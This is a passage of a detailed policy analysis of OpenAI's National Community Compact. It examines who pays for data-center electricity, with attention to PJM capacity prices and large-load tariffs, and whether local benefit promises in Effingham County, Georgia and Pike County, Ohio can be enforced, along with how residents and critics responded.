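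The projection could be wrong if the expected growth doesn't arrive. If the utility builds plants for ten large customers and only six come, other customers may have to pay for the unused capacity. Georgia Power also earns a profit on what it builds, which gives it a reason to be optimistic. The $950 million is a total for all its large customers, with no separate figure for OpenAI's site. Even with the $15 benefit, a household would pay $5 more than before if other costs added $20 to its monthly bill.

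### What have large-load tariffs achieved?

A state commission doesn't have to rely on a company's promise, because it can write the same protections into a large-load tariff.

Ohio has one of the best-known examples. In July 2025 its commission approved special terms for new data centers of more than 25 MW served by AEP Ohio, the utility for Columbus and much of southern Ohio. A data center must pay for at least 85% of the power it reserves, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years, including a four-year start-up period. It must also show that it can afford this, and it owes an exit fee if it cancels. A company that reserves 1,000 MW and uses only 500 MW pays as if it had used 850 MW.

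Within a few months, the tariff had cut AEP Ohio's list of data center requests from about 30 GW to about 13 GW. Ohio didn't necessarily lose 17 GW of real data centers, because developers often ask several utilities for power for the same project and build wherever they get it first. Such requests cost developers little when they carry no obligation, but a utility that believes them may build far too much. Making requests expensive helps the utility identify the serious ones.

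The Ohio tariff protects other customers well from paying for unused lines and substations. It can't do much about capacity prices, because AEP Ohio delivers power but doesn't own the plants that produce it, and its customers depend on PJM's market.

OpenAI says the first 800 MW at its planned site in Pike County, Ohio, for example, should be available in 2028 and rely mainly on existing AEP infrastructure. Using existing lines is good for local customers, since the utility has less to build and gains a large customer to share the cost. But the site would also add 800 MW of demand in a region that is already short of capacity. Unless new power plants come with it, that could raise the price of power in New Jersey, even if OpenAI pays AEP everything it owes.

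Georgia's commission adopted a rule in January 2025 for new customers of more than 100 MW. It lets Georgia Power require longer contracts and minimum payments from them, and recover the cost of new equipment as construction proceeds. Because Georgia Power owns power plants, its contracts can cover generation as well as wires, so they can block more of the ways costs reach other customers than a tariff in Ohio can. It is too early to judge the effect on customers because the projected savings don't begin until 2029.

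A separate rate for one data center, like the one in OpenAI's January plan for Wisconsin, makes it easier to see whether households are subsidizing the site, because its costs are not mixed with everyone else's.

These commitments are weak because they last only twelve years. A power plant runs for much longer, so other customers could have to pay what is still owed on it if the data center leaves. A commission could require longer contracts, or let the utility recover the plant's cost faster, while the data center is still there. Either change would make the data center pay more and reduce the risk to the utility's other customers.

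In its policy blueprint, OpenAI asks state commissions to require financial assurances from all large users. But state commissions don't run PJM's auctions, so this proposal would not stop the rise in capacity prices either.

### Can anyone keep the market price down?

The market monitor has proposed that new data centers bring their own new generation. If a site adds 1,000 MW of demand and an equal amount of reliable new supply, the capacity price should stay about the same. According to the American Public Power Association, the monitor said this would limit or eliminate the effect of uncertain forecasts of data center demand on other customers, although the effect of existing data centers would remain.

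In the version BTW Media reported, data centers that can't bring their own power plants could buy capacity separately under 15-year contracts. This would give investors the certainty they now lack and keep the cost of the new plants out of the auction that sets everyone else's price. But a gas plant can take longer to build than a data center, and the companies are in a hurry.

PJM's staff suggested the smaller step of making large customers post financial security for the capacity they plan to buy, according to Utility Dive. That would apply the idea behind OpenAI's assurances, which cover the utility's equipment, to the regional auction as well. A developer with three requests for one project would have to put up money for all three, so the forecast would probably shrink, as AEP Ohio's list did.

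In July 2026 PJM's board went further and proposed an extra "backstop" auction to buy more capacity, along with plans for cutting power to data centers during shortages (Howland, 2026, *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*). The proposals need a response from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power markets. In August, *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* (Patel, 2026) described them as part of a wider set of reforms. If PJM charges the backstop's cost to the data centers that need the extra capacity, OpenAI's promise to pay its full electricity cost would cover it, but if PJM spreads the cost over everyone, the promise would cover only OpenAI's share.

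The monitor and state ratepayer advocates wanted faster action, and in November they asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). They argued that holding the auction on schedule could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily and would threaten reliability. Removing data centers from the forecast would lower the price, but it would be safe only if the data centers then brought their own supply or switched off when power ran short. Otherwise, PJM would have bought too little capacity for the people it serves.

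### What flexible load can and cannot save

A flexible load can reduce the market problem before a new power plant is built. If a 1,000 MW site reliably stops drawing power in the few busiest hours of the year, the region doesn't have to buy capacity for it. In the worked example, this eliminates the $10 increase and saves other customers $361 million a year, even though the site uses a great deal of power the rest of the time.

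The site gives up little, since switching off completely for 100 hours a year would reduce its electricity use by about 1.1%. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take on about 76 GW of new demand if the new customers cut their use by an average of 0.25% over the year. The site can also save a lot of money. At PJM's July price, 1,000 MW of capacity costs $119 million a year, so a company has a good commercial reason to be flexible.

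Data center companies used to reject the idea. They aimed for "five nines", or 99.999% availability, which allows about five minutes a year without power. John McCarrick, OpenAI's head of energy policy, told Geman that another large company was defending that standard about a year earlier, but that nobody seemed to be now. AI training can pause and resume more easily than a hospital's computer system can.

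Flexibility barely reduces the cost of the local substation and lines, however, because they still have to carry the site's full 1,000 MW in ordinary hours. The site also still buys almost 99% of the energy it would have bought without flexibility, which can raise hourly energy prices. Flexibility doesn't help if the developer cancels and leaves the utility with the equipment.

How much capacity the agreement replaces depends on its details, such as how long the site can go without grid power. OpenAI's *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program* mentions cold snaps in the north and heat waves in the south. Batteries can cover the few hours each afternoon when a heat wave may strain the grid, but a cold snap can last for days. A site that can switch off for only four hours would be little help on the second night, so a careful utility would still buy capacity for it. Running the site on diesel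 generators instead would relieve the grid but expose neighbors to noise and fumes.

OpenAI has agreed to cuts in electricity use of up to 1,000 MW in Effingham County. It described flexibility at all its future sites as an ambition. For sites outside Effingham County, it wrote in the program's announcement that it would settle the size, speed and length of any cut with the local utility. Without those three numbers, a grid operator can't lower its demand forecast, and other customers don't save anything.

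Regulators may end up deciding how much data centers must limit their power use. Geman reported that a Senate permitting bill would explicitly allow states to require data centers to accept such limits in exchange for grid service. FERC has also ordered grid operators to justify or reform how they connect large users, and its order encourages flexibility. A mandatory limit would help other customers more than a voluntary one, because a utility that can enforce the cut can plan to build less.

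## Can communities hold OpenAI to its promises?

Georgia Power can enforce a power cut at OpenAI's site because it has a contract and controls the supply. Most of the promises in the National Community Compact have no such backing. The compact is OpenAI's own statement, and the company treats commitments of this kind as voluntary. EconoTimes' account mentions no penalty for breaking a promise and no outside body to decide whether OpenAI has kept one. On its own, the compact almost certainly gives no county, utility or resident a right to sue. A community that wants that right needs the same promise in a document that a court or regulator will enforce.

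### What turns a promise into an obligation?

In American law, a promise usually becomes a contract when the other side gives something in return. If a company fails to deliver 400 promised jobs, a county can sue if it granted a tax break in exchange for them, but usually not if it only read about them on the company's website. Regulators and lawmakers can also impose obligations that a company never agreed to.

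| Instrument | Who can usually enforce it | What they can get |
|---|---|---|
| Development agreement | The local government that signed it | Money, or a court order to perform |
| Community benefits agreement | The residents' groups or unions that signed it | Money, or a court order to perform |
| Utility contract or large-load tariff | The utility and the state commission | Minimum payments, exit fees, a cut in supply |
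| Permit condition | The agency that issued the permit | Fines, a halt to work, loss of the permit |
| Tax deal with a clawback | The authority that granted the tax break | Repayment |
| Statute or local ordinance | Officials, and residents if the law allows it | Fines, damages, court orders |
| The compact alone | Probably nobody | Bad publicity for OpenAI |

Who signs an agreement largely determines who can enforce it. If the county signs and its board would rather not sue its largest taxpayer, residents usually can't sue in its place, because courts look for clear evidence that the parties meant to give outsiders that right. A community benefits agreement avoids this problem because the residents' own groups are parties to it.

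The wording of a contract also affects how well a community can enforce it. Suppose OpenAI signed a promise to publish a noise study every year and then skipped one. The neighbors would struggle to prove how much money the missing study cost them, so a court might award them almost nothing. A carefully written contract would set the damages in advance, perhaps at $10,000 for each day the study is late.

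Courts sometimes enforce a promise without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. A school district that hired kitchen staff because OpenAI had promised it a grant might have a case, but a resident who had only expected quieter fans would have a very weak one.

The local compacts could be much stronger than the national one. They would be ordinary contracts if OpenAI signed each one with a county or residents' group and included deadlines and penalties. EconoTimes reported that residents would help shape the local compacts, but did not report who would sign them.

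### What has OpenAI signed in Effingham County?

OpenAI plans to build a $20 billion, 3.2 GW data center called Project Camellia in Effingham County, Georgia, which is near Savannah and has about 75,000 residents. Chris Lehane described it as the first site where OpenAI is "going in at the ground level" to design and build, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Plans $20B Data Center in Effingham County*. That early involvement should make the compact at least as likely to matter here as at any other site.

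On July 21, 2026, the county's development authority, an unelected board that recruits employers, approved a 26-page memorandum of understanding. Such memorandums are often non-binding, but The Current GA's *Anatomy of a secret coastal Georgia data center deal* (2026) reports that this one commits the company to investing $4 billion and creating 80 jobs in each of five phases between 2028 and 2034. That adds up to $20 billion and 400 jobs.

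The contract is with Octans GA LLC, an OpenAI affiliate registered in Delaware. A parent company generally doesn't have to pay an affiliate's debts unless it has guaranteed them, and The Current GA mentions no guarantee in its account. Octans has paid about $350 million for the land, so a judgment against it would have some value, but a cautious county lawyer would also want OpenAI itself to sign.

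At least one earlier Georgia deal had a stronger enforcer. The state and a joint authority of four counties, including Effingham, are both parties to the Georgia Department of Economic Development's *Hyundai Motor Group Economic Development Agreement* (2022), for a car plant in the same region. A state can better afford a long lawsuit and depends less on any one taxpayer.

The authority granted OpenAI a 50% property tax abatement for 15 years, as the authority's chief executive, Brandt Herndon, confirmed in the Effingham Herald's *How OpenAI's Effingham Data Center Moved Forward Without Public Input*. Herndon expects OpenAI to pay about $870 million over that time. Since that is half the normal bill, the abatement saves the company roughly the same amount, or about $2.2 million for each of the 400 promised jobs.

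The abatement relies on a public authority's exemption from property tax. The authority takes title to the land and leases it to the company, which makes agreed payments in place of the tax. The Effingham County Industrial Development Authority's *Intergovernmental Agreement* (2024) describes a program of this kind for "qualified lessees". In principle, if the company stopped paying, the authority could end the lease and return the property to the ordinary tax rolls.

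In late August, however, the authority didn't hold the title because it had just sold the land to Octans. It would have to take the title back before the tax break could start, according to The Current GA's *Effingham promises homeowner tax breaks from part of OpenAI windfall* (2026). That transfer gives the authority a chance to ask for more, although the memorandum may already oblige it to cooperate.

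The authority has already improved the terms once. OpenAI would have shared in the savings when the county, the schools and the authority cut their tax rates for 2026, but an amendment fixed the rate for OpenAI's payments at 32.537 mills, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Approves 6-Mill Property Tax Cut* (2026). A mill is $1 of tax per $1,000 of assessed value, and Georgia assesses property at 40% of market value. For each $1 billion of property, OpenAI would therefore pay about $13 million a year at the full rate and $6.5 million after the discount.

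OpenAI's payments still depend on how much it builds. *Georgia County Official Says Data Center Will Cut Property Taxes* (Jarrett, 2026) reports that the county manager expected $2.5 million for the county and $3.5 million for the schools in 2027, rising to $27 million and $39 million by 2032. If OpenAI stopped after two phases, the county would receive far less than it had planned for, even if the company paid everything the formula required. OpenAI may also hire its own appraiser, subject to the county's approval. This could lead to disputes over the appraisal, because servers make up much of a data center's cost and lose value quickly.

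Neither The Current GA nor the Effingham Herald reports a clawback for missed job or investment targets. Such terms would not be unusual in Georgia. The Stephens County Development Authority's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) with the recycling company SungEel includes separate schedules for judging whether the company has met its job and investment goals, and a standard form for its annual report. OpenAI's policy blueprint asks governments to publish incentive terms and include clawbacks. OpenAI's Georgia deal falls short at least on publication, since The Current GA had to file 12 open-records requests to report on it.

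OpenAI's contract with Georgia Power is probably its strongest commitment in Effingham, but the public can't read it. The companies sent a draft of about 100 pages to the state's Public Service Commission on July 15. The commission can review the contract but cannot veto it.

When demand is high, the contract lets Georgia Power cut deliveries by up to 1,000 MW, just under a third of the site's eventual 3,200 MW. The utility makes the cut itself, so it doesn't need to sue anyone or wait for OpenAI to cooperate. But residents don't know how often it may do this, for how long, or what it would owe OpenAI afterward.

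OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* also promised that the project would not raise residents' electricity rates. The company said state rules forbid passing the project's costs on to existing customers. The commission's rule for large customers lets Georgia Power ask for stricter contract terms, so the strength of this protection depends partly on what the utility demanded.

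A household that suspected it was paying for the project would have to complain to the commission, since it has no contract with OpenAI. Georgians have an advantage over residents of many other states because they elect their five commissioners. Two Democrats had recently won seats, largely because of public anger at Georgia Power over the cost of its nuclear plants.

### What has OpenAI only announced there?

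The largest unsigned promise is $80 million in community benefits. A person familiar with the talks told The Current GA that OpenAI raised its offer from $20 million to $80 million shortly before the July 21 vote. The memorandum does not include the sum, although the two sides were still settling last-minute details at the time. Aaron McLear, an OpenAI vice president, said the money would come.

Leaving the promise out of the contract was a serious mistake if the authority wanted to be sure of the money. Many contracts include a clause establishing them as the whole agreement between the parties. If this one does, the authority would find it especially hard to sue over a promise OpenAI made outside it. In late August it was also unclear whether the $80 million would be new money or would come out of what OpenAI had already paid for the land. OpenAI did not respond to The Current GA's request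 for comment.

OpenAI has also offered up to $71 million in credits for Codex, its tool for writing software. Unused credits cost OpenAI nothing. In Ohio, it offers students $100 each. At that rate, $71 million would cover 710,000 people, more than nine times the population of Effingham County, so most of the credits would have to go to people outside the county.

The $4.8 million grant for school meals is smaller but easier to check, because parents will notice whether lunch is free. It comes to about $343 for each of the county's 14,000 students, or $1.90 per school day over a year, so it probably lasts a year at most. OpenAI would not have to renew it unless it signed an agreement to do so.

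The safest money is the $350 million Octans has already paid for the land. The authority has agreed to pass $90 million of it to the county and the schools over three years. But Raymond Carver, whose property is close to the site, worried that the county could face "clawback lawsuits" if something went wrong. A county may also find it harder to confront a company after using that company's money to cut taxes.

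### Can the county use its permits?

A county usually has the most power over a developer when the developer needs a rezoning, because the county can refuse or attach conditions. OpenAI didn't need a rezoning in Effingham. The land has been zoned for industry since 2006, and in January 2025 the commissioners unanimously listed data centers as a permitted use in light industrial districts. In April they extended the rule to heavy industrial districts.

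The county could still review the site plan. On November 3, Commissioner Roger Burdette asked for a delay to get clearer assurances about noise and safety, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Tables OpenAI Project Camellia Data Center Plan* (2026). Richard Modliszewski, representing Octans, answered that the plan was preliminary and many engineering details would come in the later development plan, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Effingham delays vote on site plan* (2026).

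Two weeks later the commissioners unanimously approved the site plan. The Statesboro Herald's *OpenAI site plan for $20-billion Effingham County data center passes* (2026) noted that OpenAI needs more approvals before construction. The development plan therefore gives the county a late chance to turn a promise about noise into a condition. The county's power is limited because it generally can't refuse a plan that meets its existing rules.

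A noise ordinance would be simpler. The county could set a maximum noise level at the property line and fine businesses for each day they exceed it. The ordinance would bind OpenAI without its consent and would usually cover existing businesses as well as new ones.

Federal law gives residents one more tool. The Effingham Herald's *Effingham County to Vote on OpenAI Data Center Plan on Election Day* (2026) reports that the project involves a federal permit to fill 72 acres of wetlands. The federal government can penalize a company that violates such a permit, and the Clean Water Act lets private citizens sue over some violations. But the permit protects only wetlands and water, so it won't help residents with their power bills.

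### What can Pike County enforce?

OpenAI's site in Pike County, Ohio, is much larger. The company has agreed to take about 8 GW of computing capacity, not counting power for cooling, on and around the grounds of a former uranium plant. According to OpenAI's August 17 announcement, SB Energy, a developer owned by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, will "build, own, and operate" the data center, and OpenAI will lease it for 20 years.

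The main document OpenAI has signed is the lease, a contract between two companies. It obliges OpenAI to pay rent as SB Energy completes each part of the site. The county isn't a party to it, so it probably can't enforce it. The project has also signed a memorandum with North America's Building Trades Unions, a federation of construction unions. The memorandum may give the unions some rights of their own.

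OpenAI puts the benefits for Pike County and Ohio at more than $160 million:

| Part of the package | Amount | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Community grant fund | $40 million | OpenAI |
| Earlier community agreement | $40 million | SB Energy |
| Codex credits for Ohio students | Up to $84 million | OpenAI |

Just over half of the total is credits, and about a quarter is OpenAI's own cash. The credits are worth $84 million only if nearly all of Ohio's 844,000 eligible students claim their $100. If only a quarter did, the credits would be worth $21 million. Pike County would get little of either amount, since the offer covers students across the state.

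SB Energy's $40 million is the part most likely to be enforceable, because OpenAI calls it an "existing" agreement, though the county's rights would depend on who signed the agreement and on its terms. OpenAI's own $40 million is only an announcement. The two companies later jointly committed $6 million for childcare. If that comes out of the two $40 million funds, it doesn't add to the total.

The electricity promise has a different weakness, because OpenAI made it on another company's behalf. OpenAI wrote that SB Energy, not Ohio customers, would pay the full cost of the grid upgrades and transmission lines the site needs. SB Energy plans a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026). If some of that cost ended up on household bills, OpenAI could reply that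 SB Energy had broken the promise.

Ohio's regulators offer better protection than the announcement does. AEP Ohio's tariff for large data centers, which includes minimum payments and exit fees, should apply to any power the site takes through that utility. Its terms bind the customer regardless of any voluntary promises.

The Ohio Community Compact that OpenAI plans to write with residents is probably Pike County's best chance to hold the company to its promises. To make the terms binding, the county would need SB Energy's signature as well as OpenAI's, because SB Energy will run the cooling equipment and generators. The US Department of Energy, which controls part of the land, could also put conditions in its own agreements with the developer.

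### Which sites do the words "owns and operates" leave out?

The National Community Compact does not appear to cover Pike County, because SB Energy will own and operate the site. OpenAI still used the childcare money there as an example when it introduced the compact. A reader could easily conclude that Pike County would get the compact's other protections too.

Other companies also have the main role at most of OpenAI's better-known sites. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Oracle had started building the Abilene site for OpenAI and that SB Energy would develop the one in Milam County, Texas. Abilene runs on Oracle's cloud service, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*. Related Digital developed the Saline Township site in Michigan for Oracle and OpenAI, according to Sataua's article. Bishop's *Oracle Confirms OpenAI as Tenant for $165B New Mexico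 AI Data Center* (2026) reports that STACK Infrastructure and BorderPlex Digital Assets lead the project in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, with Oracle as the main tenant.

| Site | Main companies besides OpenAI | Does the compact cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | No |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital, Oracle | No |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage, Oracle | No |
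| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK, BorderPlex, Oracle | No |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | Probably not |
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy | No |
| Effingham County, Georgia | None as owner or operator | Probably |

Of the seven sites, only Effingham seems to fall under the compact. Pike County alone will have at least two and a half times Effingham's capacity, so most of the power at OpenAI's announced sites is outside the compact.

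Even in Effingham, OpenAI would not literally own its site, because the development authority must hold title to the land during the tax break. OpenAI would keep control of the land and surely doesn't read its promise that literally. But a lawyer drafting a binding version would define "owns" to include a site that the company leases from a public authority for tax reasons.

EconoTimes reported no statement from OpenAI about whether partners' sites would get the same terms. OpenAI has made separate promises for some of those sites, as in Ohio, and its January plan covered every Stargate site. Residents elsewhere may have to seek money from the partner. In Doña Ana County, for example, Oracle is contributing $360 million for schools and infrastructure.

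A developer's promises can be enforceable even at a site outside the compact. Saline Township's board at first refused to rezone farmland for the data center. Related Digital sued, arguing that the refusal broke Michigan's rule against exclusionary zoning, which stops local governments from completely banning a lawful land use when there is a demonstrated need for it. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the two sides quickly settled. The township had to allow the project, and in return Related Digital pledged to invest $10 million in the township, protect local water and create a fund for eventually dismantling the site.

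The township gave up its power to reject the project, and $10 million is small compared with a $7 billion project. But it could ask a court to enforce the terms of its consent agreement. It also has a fund for when the site closes, a stage that the published accounts of OpenAI's compact do not mention.

OpenAI could extend similar protection to Pike County by putting the compact's terms into its lease and giving the county the right to enforce them. SB Energy would have to agree to the change. OpenAI would have had more bargaining power before it signed in August, because SB Energy now has its tenant for 20 years.

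## How did residents, critics, industry and officials receive the compact?

Reporters quoted few residents on the National Community Compact. The first people to judge it in print were mostly strategists and technology writers, and much of their commentary was about OpenAI's new name for data centers. Residents spoke at public meetings later in November, in Effingham County, Georgia, and Pike County, Ohio, but they talked about the projects near their homes. Their comments don't show what they thought of the compact or whether they had heard of it.

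### Effingham County

Effingham is the one announced site that probably falls under the compact, so opinion there is the best early test of it. But many people in the county had made up their minds about OpenAI months earlier. The company announced the project on July 22, and at an open house the next day residents said they felt blindsided and asked why there had been no public meetings or votes beforehand, according to the Coastal Courier's *Open AI comes to Effingham* (2026). In August, residents questioned the commissioners about power, water, noise and transparency while protesters stood outside, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham Residents Press Commissioners Over OpenAI Data Center* (2026). By then, a new opposition group co-founded by Alexis Lane, Anna Lee HeidtHarris and others had more than 100 members, according to the Effingham Herald's *Protect Effingham Alliance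 Forms Amid OpenAI Data Center Concerns* (2026). In September, the Statesboro Herald's *OpenAI Data Center concerns subdivision residents* (2026) described opponents at a subdivision across the street from the site.

OpenAI's promises about secrecy and early consultation closely match these complaints but came too late for Effingham. Local officials had kept the project secret for months before July, according to *Site plan for giant OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast* (Van Brimmer, 2026). By November 5, the company already had its land, tax deal and suitable zoning.

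Opponents packed the commission's meeting on November 17 and called out "shame, shame" as the commissioners debated. "Approving this was a sin, a big sin," Barbara Crowder, 89, told them. A write-in candidate the opponents backed had won almost 1,000 votes on November 3, and the week before the meeting they had filed their third lawsuit, alleging conspiracy and racketeering. The compact evidently didn't stop the new lawsuit, but the compact was only days old, and the plaintiffs had probably been preparing their case for longer.

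Commissioner Roger Burdette, whose district includes the site, did change his mind. On November 3 he wanted clearer assurances about noise and safety, and two weeks later he said the latest plan put him "much more at ease". Changes to the site plan explain this better than the compact, which OpenAI published between those dates. Van Brimmer reported that OpenAI had extended a 20-foot-high earth bank and a belt of planting meant to dampen the noise, and had rearranged the campus from four buildings into six without adding floor space. The bank blocks some of the noise, while the compact's yearly studies would only measure it.

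Burdette also told the crowd that he often heard from constituents who supported OpenAI. "It's not just you," he said. His word is the only evidence for this, and he had a reason to mention supporters because he was about to vote yes. But he may well be right, because people who are content with a project seldom attend commission meetings.

The benefits he mentioned were free school meals and lower property taxes, and both came before the compact. OpenAI agreed to pay for breakfast and lunch for the current school year, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Will Pay $4.8M for Effingham School Meals* (2026). County leaders had been making the tax argument since July, when they said the project could eliminate the county's property tax on owner-occupied homes and create up to 1,000 permanent jobs, the Effingham Herald reported. (OpenAI's agreement with the development authority commits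 it to only 400 jobs.)

In an October interview in Effingham County, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that "trust is earned over long periods of time" and would depend on whether OpenAI kept its commitments, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI CFO* (2026). By that standard, nobody in Effingham could judge the compact in November, because OpenAI doesn't plan to start construction until early 2027 and its first noise study may be more than a year after that.

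### Pike County

About 100 people filled a meeting room on November 24 to comment on the Pike County project, according to WKKJ's *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (2026). The county commissioners had asked for their views on a non-binding list of terms negotiated with SB Energy, the developer that will own the data centers and lease most of their capacity to OpenAI.

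Residents had good reason to concentrate on SB Energy, because the compact doesn't appear to cover the site. Under the draft terms, SB Energy would pay local governments and organizations between $3 billion and $4 billion, mostly in place of ordinary taxes, if it completes all 17 planned buildings. OpenAI's grant fund for the community is $40 million, or about 1% of that.

*Do our lives not matter?* (Salley, 2026) reports that speakers talked about water, noise, their homes, land that had tested as contaminated, relatives who had died of cancer, and letters from people wanting to buy their land. Vina Colley, a local activist, has fought over contamination from the old uranium plant for more than forty years. OpenAI's commitments for every future site, quoted at length in Slashdot's *OpenAI Responds to US Midterm Elections With New Commitment to Communities* (2026), cover water and noise but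 not contaminated soil or pressure to sell. A national list could hardly include every local fear. The separate Ohio Community Compact that OpenAI has promised could address these two, and if it doesn't, many of those who attended will probably ignore it.

John Oberle, Pike County's lawyer, told the meeting that nothing had been decided. He said the outreach had included 25 open houses and more than 28,000 postcards. The county has about 27,000 residents, so the postcards must have gone well beyond the county or reached the same homes several times. Oberle also expected 25,000 to 30,000 construction workers, enough to roughly double the county's population if they all lived there at once. He conceded that there would be "some disruption".

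Those jobs explain why construction unions would want the project. North America's Building Trades Unions signed a memorandum with the developers, but this shows support for one project, not the unions' view of the compact. Similarly, Sataua's article about the compact pictures protesters in Saline, Michigan, but they were demonstrating on July 30, three months before OpenAI published the compact, against a site the compact does not include.

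### Does "compute campus" describe anything better?

Before the election, an OpenAI spokesperson defended the new name, saying it "better describes the scale and role of the infrastructure we're building for AI", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's plan to make data centers less hated* (2026). After the compact came out, a spokesperson told Sataua that the company wanted these sites to "support lasting local jobs and economic development beyond our facilities".

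Allen Adamson, a veteran brand strategist, told Sataua, "You can't rename your way out of a problem." He compared the change to Facebook renaming itself Meta, which he saw as partly an attempt to escape the backlash against social media. The company still ran the same social network afterward. He also thought "campus" promised too much, because it suggests a university. The buildings hold servers and power equipment, and OpenAI's researchers work elsewhere.

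Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the AI safeguards campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, expected the compact's name to confuse residents at first but ultimately make no difference. Once they understood the plan, he said, they would still see "a big ugly thing in my neighborhood" that used water and raised their bills.

Steinhauser is guessing at what residents would say, but the guess fits what people told pollsters about resource use and costs. It also fits what OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote on the day of the announcement. A new name does not address affordability, corporate power or communities losing control of their futures, the worries he acknowledged data centers had come to stand for.

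Adamson's complaint about the word "campus" is weaker. Developers and reporters already use it for a group of data center buildings, and the 17 buildings in Pike County need a collective name. OpenAI removed "data center", the part that voters had learned to dislike.

Adamson said a new name works best when it follows an improvement in the product, because customers then have a reason to look again. But OpenAI announced the name and the promised improvements together, years before anyone could visit a site built under the new rules.

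So far the name hasn't caught on in coverage of local meetings. Headlines about the Effingham and Pike County meetings in Van Brimmer's newspaper, the Statesboro Herald and WKKJ all used "data center".

### What did critics make of the promises?

The limit on nondisclosure agreements got one of the warmer responses. TechRadar called it a notable change for an industry that had often treated the promise of technological progress as a sufficient argument. But the compact itself seems to promise only that OpenAI won't require such agreements. The company's announcement, as quoted by Slashdot, was firmer, saying it "will not use" them, so a county attorney should ask which version applies.

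Readers of technology sites were more sarcastic. Gilmoure, the Slashdot user who submitted the story, wrote that OpenAI used to arrive like a juggernaut and would now be "dangling friendly carrots". One reply was titled "It's easy for OpenAI to talk the talk". These comments show the mood among people who follow the industry, but the writers may not live near a data center.

Some of the sharpest criticism of OpenAI's policy writing predates the compact. When the company published an earlier policy guide, Mitch Jones of the environmental group Food & Water Watch dismissed its recommendations as "vague and unenforceable" and called for a complete halt to new data centers, according to the group's *OpenAI Releases Policy Guide to "Keep People First"*. The compact is less vague, since it includes financial assurances and yearly noise studies, but "unenforceable" is still mostly fair, at least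 until OpenAI puts the promises into signed local agreements. Even then, promises about how to build would not satisfy Jones's demand that construction stop.

A proposal published by Brookings, a Washington think tank, was much closer to what OpenAI is offering. In January, *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* (2026) urged AI companies to work out agreements with local leaders and residents on matters such as jobs, well-being and digital access. OpenAI's local compacts would cover similar matters. The important difference is that an agreement implies a second signatory, and OpenAI hasn't made clear who that would be.

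### What have other companies agreed to pay for?

Other companies had also made OpenAI's central promise. By March, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine was writing about such pledges as a category in *"Good-Neighbor" Commitments for Data Centers* (2026). The firm wrote that public scrutiny, including from a growing national network of activist groups, had prompted President Trump to announce a Ratepayer Protection Pledge early in the year.

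| Company and date | What it agrees to pay for | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, January 2026 | Utility rates high enough to cover its power costs | Its data centers |
| OpenAI, January 2026 | New power plants, lines and storage, or the grid upgrades its sites need | All Stargate sites |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Its electricity costs and grid upgrades | Its data centers |
| Google, November 5, 2026 | The full cost of electricity and related grid upgrades | One planned site in Wyoming |
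| OpenAI, November 5, 2026 | The full cost of electricity and infrastructure, with financial assurances | Future US sites it owns and operates |

According to Ramesh in The American Bazaar, Microsoft pledged to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of its power. That protects other customers as long as the cost estimate is correct. If a site costs a utility $150 million a year to serve and the rate brings in only $130 million, other customers pay the remaining $20 million, even though Microsoft has paid every bill.

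OpenAI's January plan relied more on paying for equipment directly, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026). Such payments are easier to check for a substation that serves one site than for a power line that many customers share.

Google's pledge covers only its Wyoming project, so it is narrower than OpenAI's, which applies to sites the company hasn't yet chosen. But Google's may be easier for Wyoming's regulators to check because it concerns one site and one set of bills.

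Deutscher describes Anthropic's February pledge as similar to Google's and links to an Anthropic announcement about "covering electricity price increases". Taken literally, that would go further than the compact, which doesn't cover increases in the market price. It would also be much harder to carry out, because someone would have to estimate how much of a regional price rise came from one company's data centers and then find a way to refund millions of households.

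OpenAI's clearest advantage is its financial assurances, which protect other customers if a project falls through. The accounts of the other three companies' pledges don't mention a similar guarantee, though brief summaries could easily leave one out. If the others have none, OpenAI's promise is the strongest of the four on abandoned projects but probably weaker than Anthropic's on market prices. The four companies promise much the same thing on ordinary power and grid costs.

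### The industry association and a governor-elect

The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, agreed with OpenAI that developers must keep trying to build trust with communities and public officials, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Building trust would cost the coalition's members much less than the requirement in OpenAI's blueprint that large electricity users put up money in advance.

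Dan Diorio, a coalition official, said the industry knew that many of the winners had promised moratoriums and expected them to try to enact them. "There are going to be real world consequences of that," he said, referring to the lost revenue.

Effingham's development authority expects about $870 million from OpenAI over 15 years. How much revenue a county loses by imposing a moratorium depends on how many other places have one. A county that pauses alone can lose all of it, because the developer can build in the next county. If a whole region pauses, the developer may have to wait, and each county loses some time but perhaps not the project.

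After OpenAI announced its Effingham project, for example, other counties and towns along the Georgia coast passed moratoriums, Van Brimmer reported. They did so even though they could see what Effingham stood to gain.

David Crowley, the governor-elect of Wisconsin, came close to giving OpenAI an official answer, although he was describing his own plans and not replying to the company. On November 5, the day OpenAI published the compact, he told the Associated Press that once in office he might require developers to disclose more about their water and energy use, and might shield ratepayers and taxpayers from data centers' energy costs. OpenAI had just promised versions of both and asked lawmakers to write "clear rules for how the industry builds".

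Crowley is also considering requiring a community's support before a project can go forward, whereas OpenAI promises residents only a say in its plans. The requirement's strictness would depend on how a community shows its support. A developer can usually get a city council's approval more easily than it can win a citywide vote. Janesville, in Crowley's state, now requires a citywide vote for large projects on one site.

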